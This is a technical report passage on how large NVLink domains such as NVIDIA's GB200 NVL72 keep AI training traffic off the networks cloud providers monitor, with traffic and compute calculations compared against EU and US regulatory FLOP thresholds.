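# What network monitoring misses when AI training traffic stays on NVLink and other rack-scale interconnects

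## The two networks inside an AI cluster and what a provider records

Companies train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. The accelerators in a cluster work on one model together and must exchange intermediate results throughout training over two networks. The first is a fast, short-range interconnect inside a server or rack. It joins a small group of accelerators called a scale-up domain. In systems from NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, this interconnect is NVLink. The second is the scale-out network, which connects these groups through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. It is slower per accelerator but can span a whole data center.

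A cloud provider that rents out such a cluster usually monitors only the scale-out network. Until recently this left a small gap, because a typical scale-up domain was one server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 GPUs into one domain, so traffic that used to pass through monitored switches can now stay inside the rack. How much the provider loses depends on both the number of bytes it no longer sees and the amount of information about the job it can no longer get from them. These two quantities are easy to confuse, but a provider can lose sight of many bytes and little information, or the reverse.

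### Why accelerators need to communicate

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and a backward calculation then produces a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how the error would change if that parameter changed. The gradients determine the update to the parameters.

One accelerator can do all this for a small model. In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the early language model GPT-2 on a single GPU at about 105,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second. For a model ten times larger, they assume roughly 10,000 tokens per second, at which rate training on a trillion tokens would take more than three years. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB to store them at two bytes each, and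 training often takes four to ten times that much memory, far more than one GPU holds. Developers therefore split the job across many GPUs. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days to train Llama 3 405B, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper about monitoring such jobs.

The traffic between accelerators depends on how the developer divides the work. With data parallelism, each accelerator holds a complete copy of the model, or replica, and trains it on a different share of the data. A replica too big for one accelerator can be spread across many. At every step, the replicas combine their gradients through an all-reduce, which sums numbers from many accelerators and gives each of them the result. The payload is the number of parameters times the bytes per gradient, or 256 MB for the tutorial's 128-million-parameter model. In the common ring version, each of *p* accelerators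 sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the payload, or 448 MB with eight accelerators.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One accelerator holds the first few layers, its neighbour holds the next few, and each sends its output, the activations, to the next accelerator. On the backward pass, the matching gradients travel the other way. In the tutorial's example, one transfer contains 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with 768 two-byte numbers per token, or about 50 MB in each direction.

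Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several accelerators. Each computes part of the same matrix multiplication, and they must combine the parts before the calculation can continue. The standard scheme uses four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For the same small model, each all-reduce has a payload of 50 MB, and the 12 layers need 48 of them, or about 2.4 GB in total, for every mini-batch (the portion of text that the accelerators process at one time). On the tutorial's assumed timings, an all-reduce occurs every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass.

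Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks (experts) and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different accelerators, tokens have to be sent to their experts and back, so any accelerator may need to send data to any other. This happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Avesani and colleagues put the traffic at 175 MB per accelerator per layer in a group of eight.

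Large runs combine several of these methods. The byte counts above come from a toy model, and the proportions change with scale because gradients grow with the parameter count, while activations grow with the batch, the sequence length and the width of the layers. How often each method communicates changes less. Tensor parallelism communicates several times in every layer and data parallelism once per update, so engineers usually keep tensor-parallel groups on the fastest links and send pipeline and data-parallel traffic over the slower network. A provider who watches only the slower network therefore sees mostly gradients and pipeline transfers, with little or no tensor-parallel traffic.

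### The GB200 NVL72

The rack holds 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the system. Each switch tray contains two NVSwitch chips, which join NVLink connections as a network switch joins cables. Every GPU has 18 links, one to each of the 18 chips, as NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* explains. The 72 GPUs therefore have 1,296 links in total, which fill all 72 ports on every chip. *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, from the cloud provider Nebius, points out that no GPU is connected directly to another, even within one tray. Any two GPUs in the rack therefore communicate through the switch chips, whether or not they share a tray.

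The links run through passive cartridges at the back of the rack, which hold about 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of two miles, according to DCD's *Nvidia announces liquid cooled GB200 NVL72 system with 72 Blackwell GPUs*.

Each compute tray also has four 400-gigabit-per-second network cards, one per GPU, that connect to the scale-out switches outside the rack. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* also lists a network for storage and external connections, others for management, and a small one for managing NVLink and collecting its telemetry. This last network connects to each switch tray through two one-gigabit ports, which can carry measurements of NVLink traffic but have far too little bandwidth for the traffic itself.

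Some care is necessary in comparing the speeds. NVIDIA quotes 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, and that figure counts both directions; NVIDIA's technical introduction to the rack calls it "bidirectional throughput". SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* page gives the one-way figure, 900 GB/s. The network card's 400 gigabits per second is already a one-way figure, and at eight bits to the byte it comes to 50 GB/s. Per GPU and per direction, then:

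900 GB/s ÷ 50 GB/s = 18

Dividing 1.8 TB/s by 50 GB/s gives 36, which is twice the correct ratio, because the first figure counts traffic in both directions and the second counts only one. The 130 TB/s that NVIDIA advertises for the whole rack also counts both directions, since it is 72 times 1.8 TB/s.

The 18-to-1 ratio compares capacities. Actual traffic can split differently, because a job can leave either network idle for much of the time. The ratio is also 18 in the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server of the same chip generation, which has 14.4 TB/s of total NVLink bandwidth and eight network cards of up to 400 gigabits per second each, according to NVIDIA's specifications. Later racks have a lower ratio because their network cards are faster. NVIDIA lists 800 gigabits per second per GPU for the GB300 NVL72, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 1.6 terabits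 for the Vera Rubin NVL72.

| System | GPUs in one NVLink domain | NVLink per GPU, one way | Scale-out network per GPU, one way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 9 |

For an observer, the NVL72 changed the size of the NVLink domain. NVIDIA's comparison of NVLink generations lists domains of 8 GPUs for the fourth generation and of 8 or 72 for the fifth and sixth (other makers' domains differ in size). It also lists 260 TB/s for a whole Vera Rubin rack, counting both directions, and marks the specifications as preliminary. A cluster of 576 GPUs fills eight 72-GPU racks, each a single domain. In eight-GPU servers, the same number of GPUs would form 72 domains, and any exchange between two of those servers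 would cross a switch that the provider can monitor.

Nebius gives an example of this effect. NVIDIA's recipe for training its language model Nemotron-4 340B on 128 GPUs uses tensor-parallel groups of 8, four pipeline stages and four replicas (8 × 4 × 4 = 128). On two NVL72 racks, the training software, Megatron Core, puts all four replicas of each pipeline stage in the same rack. Tensor-parallel traffic and the gradient all-reduce therefore stay on NVLink, and only pipeline transfers go between the racks. On 16 eight-GPU servers, each tensor-parallel group would have filled a server, and the gradients would have had to travel over the scale-out network. In this example, using NVL72 racks removes the gradient traffic, which occurs at every training step, from the provider's records.

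This example is small, though, and a small job can keep more of its traffic inside a rack. An NVL72 rack holds nine groups of 8 GPUs, so a run with more than nine replicas of that size has to send gradients between racks, however the software places them. Llama 3 405B used enough GPUs to fill 228 of these racks, so a job that large would have to send traffic between them.

### What a provider collects from the scale-out network

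Tenants, the customers who rent the accelerators, seldom tell the provider what they are running. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei Cloud, describe a training platform as a black box to its operator. The provider knows which machines each tenant has rented, but not how many jobs run on them, which machines belong to which job, or how the tenant has split the model. Profiling software inside the job could supply this information, but it requires changes to the tenant's code or configuration and can slow training, by 5% for one tool that Jiang and colleagues cite. The network is the only place where the provider can observe jobs without the tenant's cooperation.

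The crudest instrument on the network is the port counter, a running total of the bytes or packets that have passed through one switch port. Two readings give the average rate between them. Training traffic comes in short bursts near the full speed of the link, separated by quieter stretches of computation, so very frequent readings could show the timing of the training steps, while one reading a minute gives only an average. A port counter also does not record where the bytes went.

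A flow record is a log entry for one transfer. In the system that Jiang and colleagues describe, it contains the start time, the source and destination addresses, the switches along the way, the size and the duration, but none of the transferred data. With enough of these records, a provider can map which GPUs exchange data with each other and at what intervals.

Mirroring goes further, because the switch copies packets as they pass and sends the copies to a separate server. One common tool, ERSPAN, can copy just the relevant portions of each packet, and Jiang and colleagues name it as a usual source of flow information. Mirroring places very little burden on the tenant's job. The copied packets are fairly easy to interpret on Ethernet clusters that use RoCE v2, a protocol that lets a network card read and write another machine's memory directly. RoCE v2 wraps its data in ordinary internet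 packets, so standard capture software works on it. Avesani and colleagues picked out the bursts of gradient traffic from packets captured in a laboratory cluster of seven GPUs. The all-reduce took 170 milliseconds with two GPUs and 340 with seven. Both papers deal with Ethernet, whereas NVIDIA's reference design for GB200 clusters connects the racks with InfiniBand, which has its own protocol and tools.

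None of the three instruments records traffic inside the scale-up domain. Jiang and colleagues write that tensor-parallel traffic inside a machine "remains unobservable to network switches", though they were describing individual machines without rack-scale NVLink. The blind spot existed before the NVL72, which extended it to nine times as many GPUs.

Providers have a commercial reason to find out which machines are working on the same training job, because they need to know this before they can diagnose a slowdown. Training is synchronous, so one slow machine or congested link holds up every other accelerator in the job, and the wasted hours can be expensive. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which network congestion accounted for more than 81% of slowdowns in large training jobs.

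Regulators may instead need to know how much computation went into a model, because some rules depend on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. A developer can report its own total, but an authority may want a second source, and the provider is an obvious candidate. The total is roughly the number of accelerators, times the rate of computation that each one sustains, times the duration. Network records are most directly useful for estimating the number and the duration. They can also help distinguish training from inference, the everyday use of a finished model, which may occupy just as many GPUs.

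### Three senses of "hidden"

Saying that NVLink traffic is "hidden" from the provider can mean three things, and the evidence for each is quite different.

The wiring alone keeps every NVLink transfer off the monitored switches, whether in an eight-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack. Some other instrument might still register the transfer.

Whether anyone can physically copy the traffic, with a network tap (a device that copies what passes along a link) or otherwise, depends on the cables, connectors and signal speeds, and on what an observer is willing to build. Avesani and colleagues say that NVLink is difficult to inspect at the packet level without specialized hardware, which is much weaker than saying that it is impossible.

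Finally, an instrument may count or copy the traffic, but the provider may be unable to read the result. The counter may be readable only by the tenant, or the copied data may be encrypted, as can happen under confidential computing, a set of hardware modes that keep a tenant's data and computation unreadable to the provider. This encryption hides the content of a transfer but leaves its size and timing roughly unchanged, so it removes little from a flow record, which doesn't include the content anyway.

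## Calculations of how much training traffic leaves the rack

Anyone who knows the size of a model and how its developer has split it can calculate how many bytes each network will carry. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) does this for large language models to show that training leaves much of a conventional scale-out network idle, so data centers could manage with fewer switches. The paper isn't about monitoring, and its first version predates the NVL72. Its traffic figures come from calculation, not from a running cluster.

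The analysis began with four GPT-style models of 146 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using published layouts for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM training software on up to 3,072 GPUs. These layouts follow the usual practice of placing each tensor-parallel group in one eight-GPU server. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 75% of the bytes transferred. For the trillion-parameter model, pairs of GPUs in the same server exchanged about 300 GB, while pairs in different servers exchanged about 6 GB.

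The 300 GB and the 6 GB are amounts per pair of GPUs, so they don't imply that 98% of all traffic stays inside the server. Tensor parallelism accounts for "over 75%" of all bytes, so up to a quarter could cross between servers.

A rough calculation supports reading the unit as gigabytes, at least for the smaller figure. If each replica occupies 512 GPUs, then six replicas fill the cluster and each GPU holds gradients for about two billion parameters, which take up 3.9 GB at two bytes each. In a ring all-reduce among six GPUs, each GPU sends 2 × 5/6 × 3.9 GB, or about 6.5 GB.

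More than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data. This sparseness helps an observer of the scale-out network, because the traffic there is small and follows a regular pattern, with most of the pairs that communicate between servers occupying the same position in their respective servers.

### Summing gradients across two domains

A second example in the paper puts the trillion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs, in 16 domains of 256. The scale-out network no longer carries all the gradient traffic. Each slice of the model has 64 copies, 32 in one domain and 32 in another, and the 64 GPUs that hold them must add up their gradients. Wang and colleagues calculated that 98% of this all-reduce traffic would stay inside the domains and 2% would cross between them.

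The split arises because a hierarchical all-reduce does as much of the adding as possible on the fast links before it uses the slow ones. Let *D* be the size of the gradients in bytes, *x* the number of copies in each domain and *y* the number of domains. In this example, *x* = 32 and *y* = 2.

First, the GPUs in each domain sum their gradients, so that each GPU ends up with the domain's total for one thirty-second of the gradients. In a ring, each GPU sends (*x* − 1)/*x* × *D* bytes in this step, so the *x* GPUs in one domain send (*x* − 1)*D* bytes in all. That is 31*D* per domain and 62*D* for the two.

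Next, each GPU combines its 1/32 share with the matching share in the other domain. Only these transfers cross the scale-out network. In general, each GPU takes part in a ring all-reduce over *D*/*x* bytes with one counterpart in every other domain, and sends 2(*y* − 1)/*y* × *D*/*x* bytes. There are *xy* GPUs, so together they send 2(*y* − 1)*D* bytes across the scale-out network, or 2*D* here.

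Every GPU now has one thirty-second of the final sum and needs the rest, which it gets from the other GPUs in its own domain. This last stage is the first one in reverse and moves another 62*D*. The share that crosses between domains is therefore:

2(*y* − 1)*D* ÷ [2*y*(*x* − 1)*D* + 2(*y* − 1)*D*] = (*y* − 1)/(*xy* − 1) = 1/63 ≈ 1.6%

This rounds to the 2% in the paper. (The paper's text gives *D*(*y* − 1)/*x* as the amount that all GPUs together exchange over the network in a gathering pass, which is half of an all-reduce. That is really the amount for one set of counterparts. The paper's own formula for the running time implies *x* times as much, which agrees with the derivation here.)

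With many domains, the share approaches 1/*x*, which would be about 12.5% with eight copies in each domain and 1.4% with 72. In the trillion-parameter example, the visible part of the all-reduce was an even smaller fraction of the job's total traffic, 0.8%, because the job also has a lot of tensor-parallel traffic.

All 64 GPUs take part in the middle stage at every training step, and each sends *D*/32 bytes to its counterpart. The provider would therefore have flow records for all of them, even though it would miss 98% of the all-reduce bytes.

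### From shares to bytes per step

A percentage can fall simply because the traffic inside the domain has grown, so the absolute number of bytes on the scale-out network is a better guide to what the provider has to work with. To get it for a whole model, add up the slices and let *D* stand for all the gradients together. If *R* is the number of replicas and *y* the number of domains, then:

visible gradient bytes per step = 2(min(*R*, *y*) − 1)*D*

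When each domain holds one or more whole replicas, it adds up their gradients internally and combines only that sum with the other domains. The *y* domains then send 2(*y* − 1)*D*, however many replicas each holds. When each replica fills several domains, no domain holds two copies of the same parameters, so all the combining happens over the scale-out network, and the *R* replicas send 2(*R* − 1)*D*. In both cases, the smaller of *y* and *R* determines the traffic.

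The formula assumes synchronous training and an efficient hierarchical all-reduce. A ring that ordered the GPUs without regard to domains could cross between domains at almost every hop and send many times more traffic out of them. The formula also assumes that each domain holds a whole number of replicas or each replica fills a whole number of domains. It counts each byte once, as it leaves a domain. A provider that added up the counters of several switches along a path would count the same byte several times.

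For a model with 8 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient, *D* is 16 GB. In eight-GPU servers, 576 GPUs form 72 domains, and the visible gradient traffic is 2 × 71 × 16 GB, or about 2,270 GB per step. In NVL72 racks, the same number of GPUs form eight domains, and the traffic falls to 2 × 7 × 16 GB, or 224 GB. These figures hold whether each GPU has its own replica or eight GPUs share one.

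| Job | Visible gradient traffic per step, 8-GPU domains | Visible gradient traffic per step, 72-GPU domains |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 576 GPUs | 2,272 GB | 224 GB |
| 8 billion parameters, 144 GPUs | 544 GB | 32 GB |
| 8 billion parameters, 72 GPUs | 256 GB | 0 |

On 576 GPUs, the larger domains remove 90% of the visible gradient bytes. The remaining 224 GB is about 0.4 GB per GPU, which a 50 GB/s network card would send in about 8 milliseconds, compared with about 79 milliseconds for eight-GPU domains. The burst is shorter, but it still occurs once per step and involves all 576 GPUs, so the provider has lost much less than 90% of the information it needs to count GPUs or time steps.

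In the last row, the job fits in one rack, so the scale-out network carries no gradient traffic and none of the regular bursts that would have revealed the training steps. Going from eight racks to two only shrinks that signal by a factor of seven. The complete loss of the signal at one rack is why the amount of training that fits on a single rack matters so much.

### A model larger than a rack

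By contrast, one replica of Meta's Llama 3 405B doesn't fit in a rack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 16 pipeline stages and tensor-parallel groups of 8 GPUs when training on 16,384 GPUs with sequences of 8,192 tokens. That makes 128 replicas of 128 GPUs each. The GPUs were in eight-GPU servers, so each replica spanned 16 NVLink domains.

A 128-GPU replica doesn't divide evenly into racks of 72, so suppose the job used 64 GPUs in each NVL72 rack and each replica spanned two racks. There would be 256 domains instead of 2,048, but still 128 replicas, so min(*R*, *y*) would stay at 128 and the gradient traffic wouldn't shrink. Filling all 72 places in order wouldn't help either, because each rack would then hold nine consecutive groups from a 16-stage pipeline and never two copies of the same stage.

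The amount takes a little more care than in the first example. Meta used fully sharded data parallelism, a version in which each GPU permanently keeps only part of the gradients and of the other training state. The two halves of the all-reduce become separate operations. One sums the gradients and leaves each GPU with its part, and the other distributes the parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* specifies four bytes per number for the first of these, or 1,620 GB for the whole model. If the parameters travel at two bytes each, the second handles 810 GB. The visible total is then:

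127 × (1,620 GB + 810 GB) ≈ 309,000 GB, or 309 TB per step

This is about 19 GB per GPU. A step covered about 16.8 million tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A step therefore lasted about six seconds at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta reports for each GPU. Traffic averaged around 3 GB/s per GPU, or 6% of a 400-gigabit card's capacity. A provider that looked only at average load might think the network was nearly idle, even though 309 TB had crossed it in one step.

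Part of the pipeline traffic does disappear from view in the larger domain. In eight-GPU servers, all 15 boundaries between neighbouring stages fall between servers. With 64 GPUs per rack, eight stages share a rack, and only one boundary falls between racks. Each token's activations in this model are 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB, so each boundary carries about 550 GB forward per step and the same amount back. Visible pipeline traffic would therefore fall from 16.5 TB to 1.1 TB per step, and total visible traffic from about 325 TB to 310 TB, a loss of only about 5%.

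Meta's actual schedule was interleaved, so each pipeline group held several separate chunks of layers and the data passed through the 16 groups more than once. With eight chunks per group, for example, there would be 127 transfers in each direction instead of 15, and the rack would hide all but 15 of them. The loss would then be about 27% of the visible bytes. The gradient traffic would be the same in both versions, and a provider could still use it to time the steps.

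This result depends on the order in which software fills the racks. Meta kept the pipeline stages of a replica close together and put data parallelism outermost, because gradient traffic tolerates the longer delays of a large network. In the Nebius example of Nemotron-4 340B, the software instead put every copy of a pipeline stage in the same rack. If Llama 3 405B ran in that order, each NVL72 rack could hold nine copies of one stage, and the 128 copies would spread over 15 racks. Gradient traffic between racks would fall to 14/127 of its former size, about a ninth, but all pipeline transfers would go between racks.

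The trillion-parameter example in *Rail-only* also violates the alignment assumption. Its 64 replicas are spread over 16 domains, but each slice has copies in only two of them, so the true figure is 2*D*, not the 30*D* that the formula gives. It is safer to replace min(*R*, *y*) with the number of domains that contain copies of any one slice. A provider seldom knows this number in advance. For a model of unknown layout, the formula gives a range, and pipeline traffic tends to be large where gradient traffic is small.

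### Why developers want larger domains

Operators build large NVLink domains to improve training performance. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 480-billion-parameter model on clusters with NVLink domains of different sizes. With about 8,000 GPUs, domain size made little difference. With about 32,000, utilisation per GPU was 87% with 32-GPU domains and 68% with eight-GPU domains.

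These percentages are relative to the throughput of a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs with 32-GPU domains, not to the chips' maximum speed. Reaching 87% of maximum speed would be more than twice what Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B (38–43%). Dividing 87 by 68 gives 1.28, so each GPU did 28% more work in 32-GPU domains than in eight-GPU domains. If relative throughput had stayed at 87%, about 25,000 GPUs in 32-GPU domains would have matched 32,000 in eight-GPU domains. Given the price of these chips, that saving is a strong commercial incentive to use larger domains.

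Developers usually grow a job by adding replicas, but the number of tokens per step can't grow indefinitely without harming the model, so each replica gets a smaller share of the batch. Its pipeline then spends more of its time filling and emptying, and it has less computation to overlap with the all-reduce. Splitting each layer across more GPUs avoids both problems. A larger domain helps large jobs because it allows a larger tensor-parallel group to stay on NVLink. Arfeen and colleagues searched for the best layout with these groups capped at 8 GPUs, capped at 16 or uncapped, and found that larger groups became necessary as the cluster grew.

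It is unclear how reliable the simulation's results are. NVL72 systems were not widely available to the team. Several team members worked at NVIDIA, which sells these systems. The simulator models the computation and communication of a single GPU in detail and extends the result to the cluster. The team compared the simulator's predictions with real runs on NVIDIA's previous generation of servers, which have eight-GPU domains. That comparison supports the general method more than the exact 19-point gap at a domain size the team couldn't test.

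An independent calculation supports this but also suggests a limit. Wang and colleagues estimated step times for clusters of 16,384 to 65,536 GPUs. For their 146-billion-parameter model, going from no NVLink domain to a domain of eight GPUs cut the step time by 43%, and going from 8 to 256 cut it by another 31%. For the trillion-parameter model, the improvement levelled off when domains grew beyond 32 GPUs. With domains of 256, that model was within 1% of an ideal cluster in which every GPU shared one domain. Developers of the largest models would therefore have little reason, on speed alone, to want domains far larger than today's, at least for models of the kind studied.

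Tenants have an ordinary reason to choose large-domain racks, so a provider can infer almost nothing from that choice about whether a tenant wants privacy.

### What the calculations leave out

All these estimates are for dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models also send tokens between experts, which adds traffic. Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic of a small mixture-of-experts model, with 128 experts on 16 eight-GPU servers, assuming that tokens spread evenly over the experts. The exchange of tokens made up 27% of all traffic and took place between every pair of GPUs.

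Larger domains don't reduce the traffic leaving them from such an exchange as much as they do for an all-reduce, because each expert receives different data, which can't be summed before it is sent. If an expert-parallel group spread its exchanges evenly over 576 GPUs, 99% of them would cross between domains of eight, and 88% would still cross between domains of 72. None would cross if the group had 72 or fewer members, all in one rack. A developer who limits the group to the size of the rack for speed also removes this traffic from the provider's view. The calculated volume is also approximate, because real routers don't spread tokens evenly.

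Long sequences also change how much gradient traffic leaves the rack. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which gives different parts of one sequence to different GPUs. Those GPUs belong to the same replica, but they hold the same parameters and must add up their gradients. The long-context layout had only 8 replicas in the usual sense, but 128 copies of each parameter. With 64 GPUs per rack and Meta's ordering, eight of these copies would share a rack. The gradient traffic leaving the rack, which didn't shrink at all in the earlier layout, would now fall by a factor of more than eight. The provider could therefore see quite different traffic from the same model on the same GPUs at two points in one training run.

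GPU failures also disrupt the regular layouts that the formula assumes. Arfeen and colleagues found that with tensor-parallel groups of 64, failures in just 0.1% of GPUs could make 6% of a cluster unusable. Their remedy lets a damaged group continue with, say, 30 GPUs instead of 32. To match it, a healthy group moves its gradients onto 30 of its GPUs before sending them over the scale-out network. The total number of bytes stays the same, but two working GPUs in the healthy group no longer send gradients over that network, so a provider that counted GPUs by their gradient traffic would slightly undercount them.

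Training jobs also generate traffic unrelated to splitting the model, which the formula doesn't include. They regularly save checkpoints, copies of their current state from which they can restart after a failure. In Meta's cluster, each GPU wrote between 1 MB and 4 GB at a time, in bursts that briefly saturated a storage network with a peak capacity of 7 TB/s. A job that fits on one rack sends no gradient traffic outside it, but it still has to read its training data from somewhere, and it will normally save its checkpoints to storage outside the rack. Data reads and checkpoint writes don't follow the once-per-step rhythm of an all-reduce, but the provider can infer from either that a job is running and roughly when it began.

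## Calculations of how large a training run fits inside one domain

A job that fits in one domain sends no traffic between accelerators over the scale-out network. Whether this matters to a provider or a regulator depends on how much training a developer can do in one domain. The chips' speed and memory and the length of the run determine that amount.

### Compute in one GB200 NVL72

SemiAnalysis rates each GPU in the rack at 2,500 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. No job reaches that peak. Suppose it sustains 40% of it, which engineers call 40% utilisation, for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

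72 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

In FP8, an eight-bit format, the peak rate doubles and the total comes to about 1.1 × 10^24.

NVIDIA advertises 360 × 10^15 operations per second for the rack in BF16, twice the 180 × 10^15 used here. The higher figure almost certainly assumes sparsity, a hardware feature that skips some multiplications by zero. Ordinary training is dense, meaning it performs all of them. NVIDIA's two figures for the four-bit format FP4 also differ by a factor of two, and the lower one matches SemiAnalysis' dense rating. Using the advertised BF16 figure would overestimate the size of the training run by a factor of two.

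The assumed 40% utilization is close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3 405B (38–43%) on an older generation of GPUs. Utilization might be somewhat higher for a job inside one rack, since it never waits for the scale-out network. It might be lower in FP8, because some parts of the calculation usually stay in a more precise format. The 90-day duration is more arbitrary. The next table shows how the BF16 result changes with both assumptions, in units of 10^23 FLOP.

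| Duration | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 90 days | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 180 days | 8.4 | 11 | 14 |
| 365 days | 17 | 23 | 28 |

Duration affects total compute far more than utilisation does, at least over the range that real jobs are likely to cover. Even the most generous case, a full year at 50% utilisation, gives 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP in FP8.

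The 90-day run takes 155,520 GPU-hours. At the $4.00 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis gives as the retail rate, it would cost about $620,000, which a small company could easily afford.

### Memory, and what a rack could usefully train

The GPUs must also hold the model. Each has 186 GB of usable memory, so the rack has 13.4 TB. A common training recipe needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the two running averages that control the size of each update. At 16 bytes each, the rack can hold about 840 billion parameters. Avesani and colleagues give a range of four to ten times the memory of the model stored at two bytes per parameter. That is 8 to 20 bytes per parameter, so the rack could hold between 670 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. All these parameter counts are upper limits, because activations also need memory.

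A developer would run out of computation long before memory. At six operations per parameter per token, a dense model of 840 billion parameters could be trained on only 110 billion tokens in 90 days, about one for every seven or eight parameters. A common rule of thumb is around 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 68 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and its training state would fill about 8% of the rack's memory. Developers often train smaller models on far more data than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. With the same computation, an 8-billion-parameter model could be trained on almost 12 trillion tokens.

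Mixture-of-experts models use more of the memory because the GPUs must store the idle experts too. A model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, would need 9.6 TB of memory and could train on 2.3 trillion tokens.

Llama 3 405B shows the difference between the two limits. Its training state would be about 6.5 TB, so a replica could fit in one NVL72 rack. Meta's layout used 128 GPUs per replica because each GPU had 80 GB of memory, and a developer planning the same run for NVL72 racks might well use fewer. But Meta's GPU count and speed over 54 days imply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take a single rack more than 13 years.

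### Comparison with legal thresholds

The European Union and two American states use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk begins at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both aimed at developers of the most advanced models, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

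One GB200 NVL72 passes the lowest of these thresholds in 16 days of BF16 training. Eight GPUs with the same rating, the number in an older domain, would need almost five months. Even with the smaller domain, a developer could therefore train a general-purpose model in this sense without using the scale-out network, but the larger domain makes this routine.

One GB200 rack would need 4.4 years to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in BF16, and 44 years for 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in 90 days takes about 18 racks for 10^25 and 179 for 10^26 in BF16, or 9 and 90 in FP8. Runs of this size on GB200 racks therefore have to send traffic between domains, where the provider can record it. NVIDIA used 456 racks in its projection for training a 1.8-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

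A provider can also calculate an upper limit on the compute without any network records, from how long the tenant rented the rack. At 100% utilisation in FP4, the fastest format, one GB200 NVL72 would perform 5.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, so no workload on that rack could reach 10^25 in that time. The provider does need to know that the tenant's other racks weren't working on the same model. A lack of traffic between racks on the scale-out network is evidence of this, because racks that exchange no gradients or activations are probably not training one model together.

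This ceiling covers only the training done on that rack during the rental. The AI Act counts cumulative training compute, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to a model. A tenant could bring a model already trained elsewhere with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the European threshold with a modest further run. The provider would see a large file arrive from storage or the internet but couldn't determine from its size alone how much compute had gone into it.

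### Vera Rubin and lower precision

The ceiling is much less useful for NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which still has 72 GPUs and is now listed by NVIDIA as available. Its dense BF16 rating is 288 × 10^15 operations per second, only 1.6 times that of the GB200 rack. Its FP8 rating is 1.26 × 10^18, which is 3.5 times the GB200 rack's FP8 rating, and its rating in NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, is 2.52 × 10^18.

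At 40% utilisation for 90 days, those rates give 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP in BF16, 3.9 × 10^24 in FP8 and 7.8 × 10^24 in NVFP4. One rack would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 230 days in FP8 or 115 days in NVFP4. The FP8 and NVFP4 figures assume that training sustains 40% of a much higher peak than in BF16, which may be optimistic. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't depend on the precision of the numbers, so a four-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one.

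NVIDIA clearly expects developers to use the lower-precision formats. It projects that Vera Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train mixture-of-experts models, and a 1.6-fold increase in BF16 speed would not easily explain that reduction.

At full speed in NVFP4, a Vera Rubin rack could perform almost 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Rental records alone therefore can't rule out a run above the EU threshold. The provider would also need to know the number format and the utilisation, and it can't measure either on the scale-out network if the whole job stays in one rack. (NVIDIA's current specifications also give slightly different bandwidths from the preliminary ones: 3 TB/s of NVLink per GPU instead of 3.6, and 0.45 TB/s of networking, both counting two directions. The ratio between the two networks is then about 7, not 9.)

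### Domains from other makers

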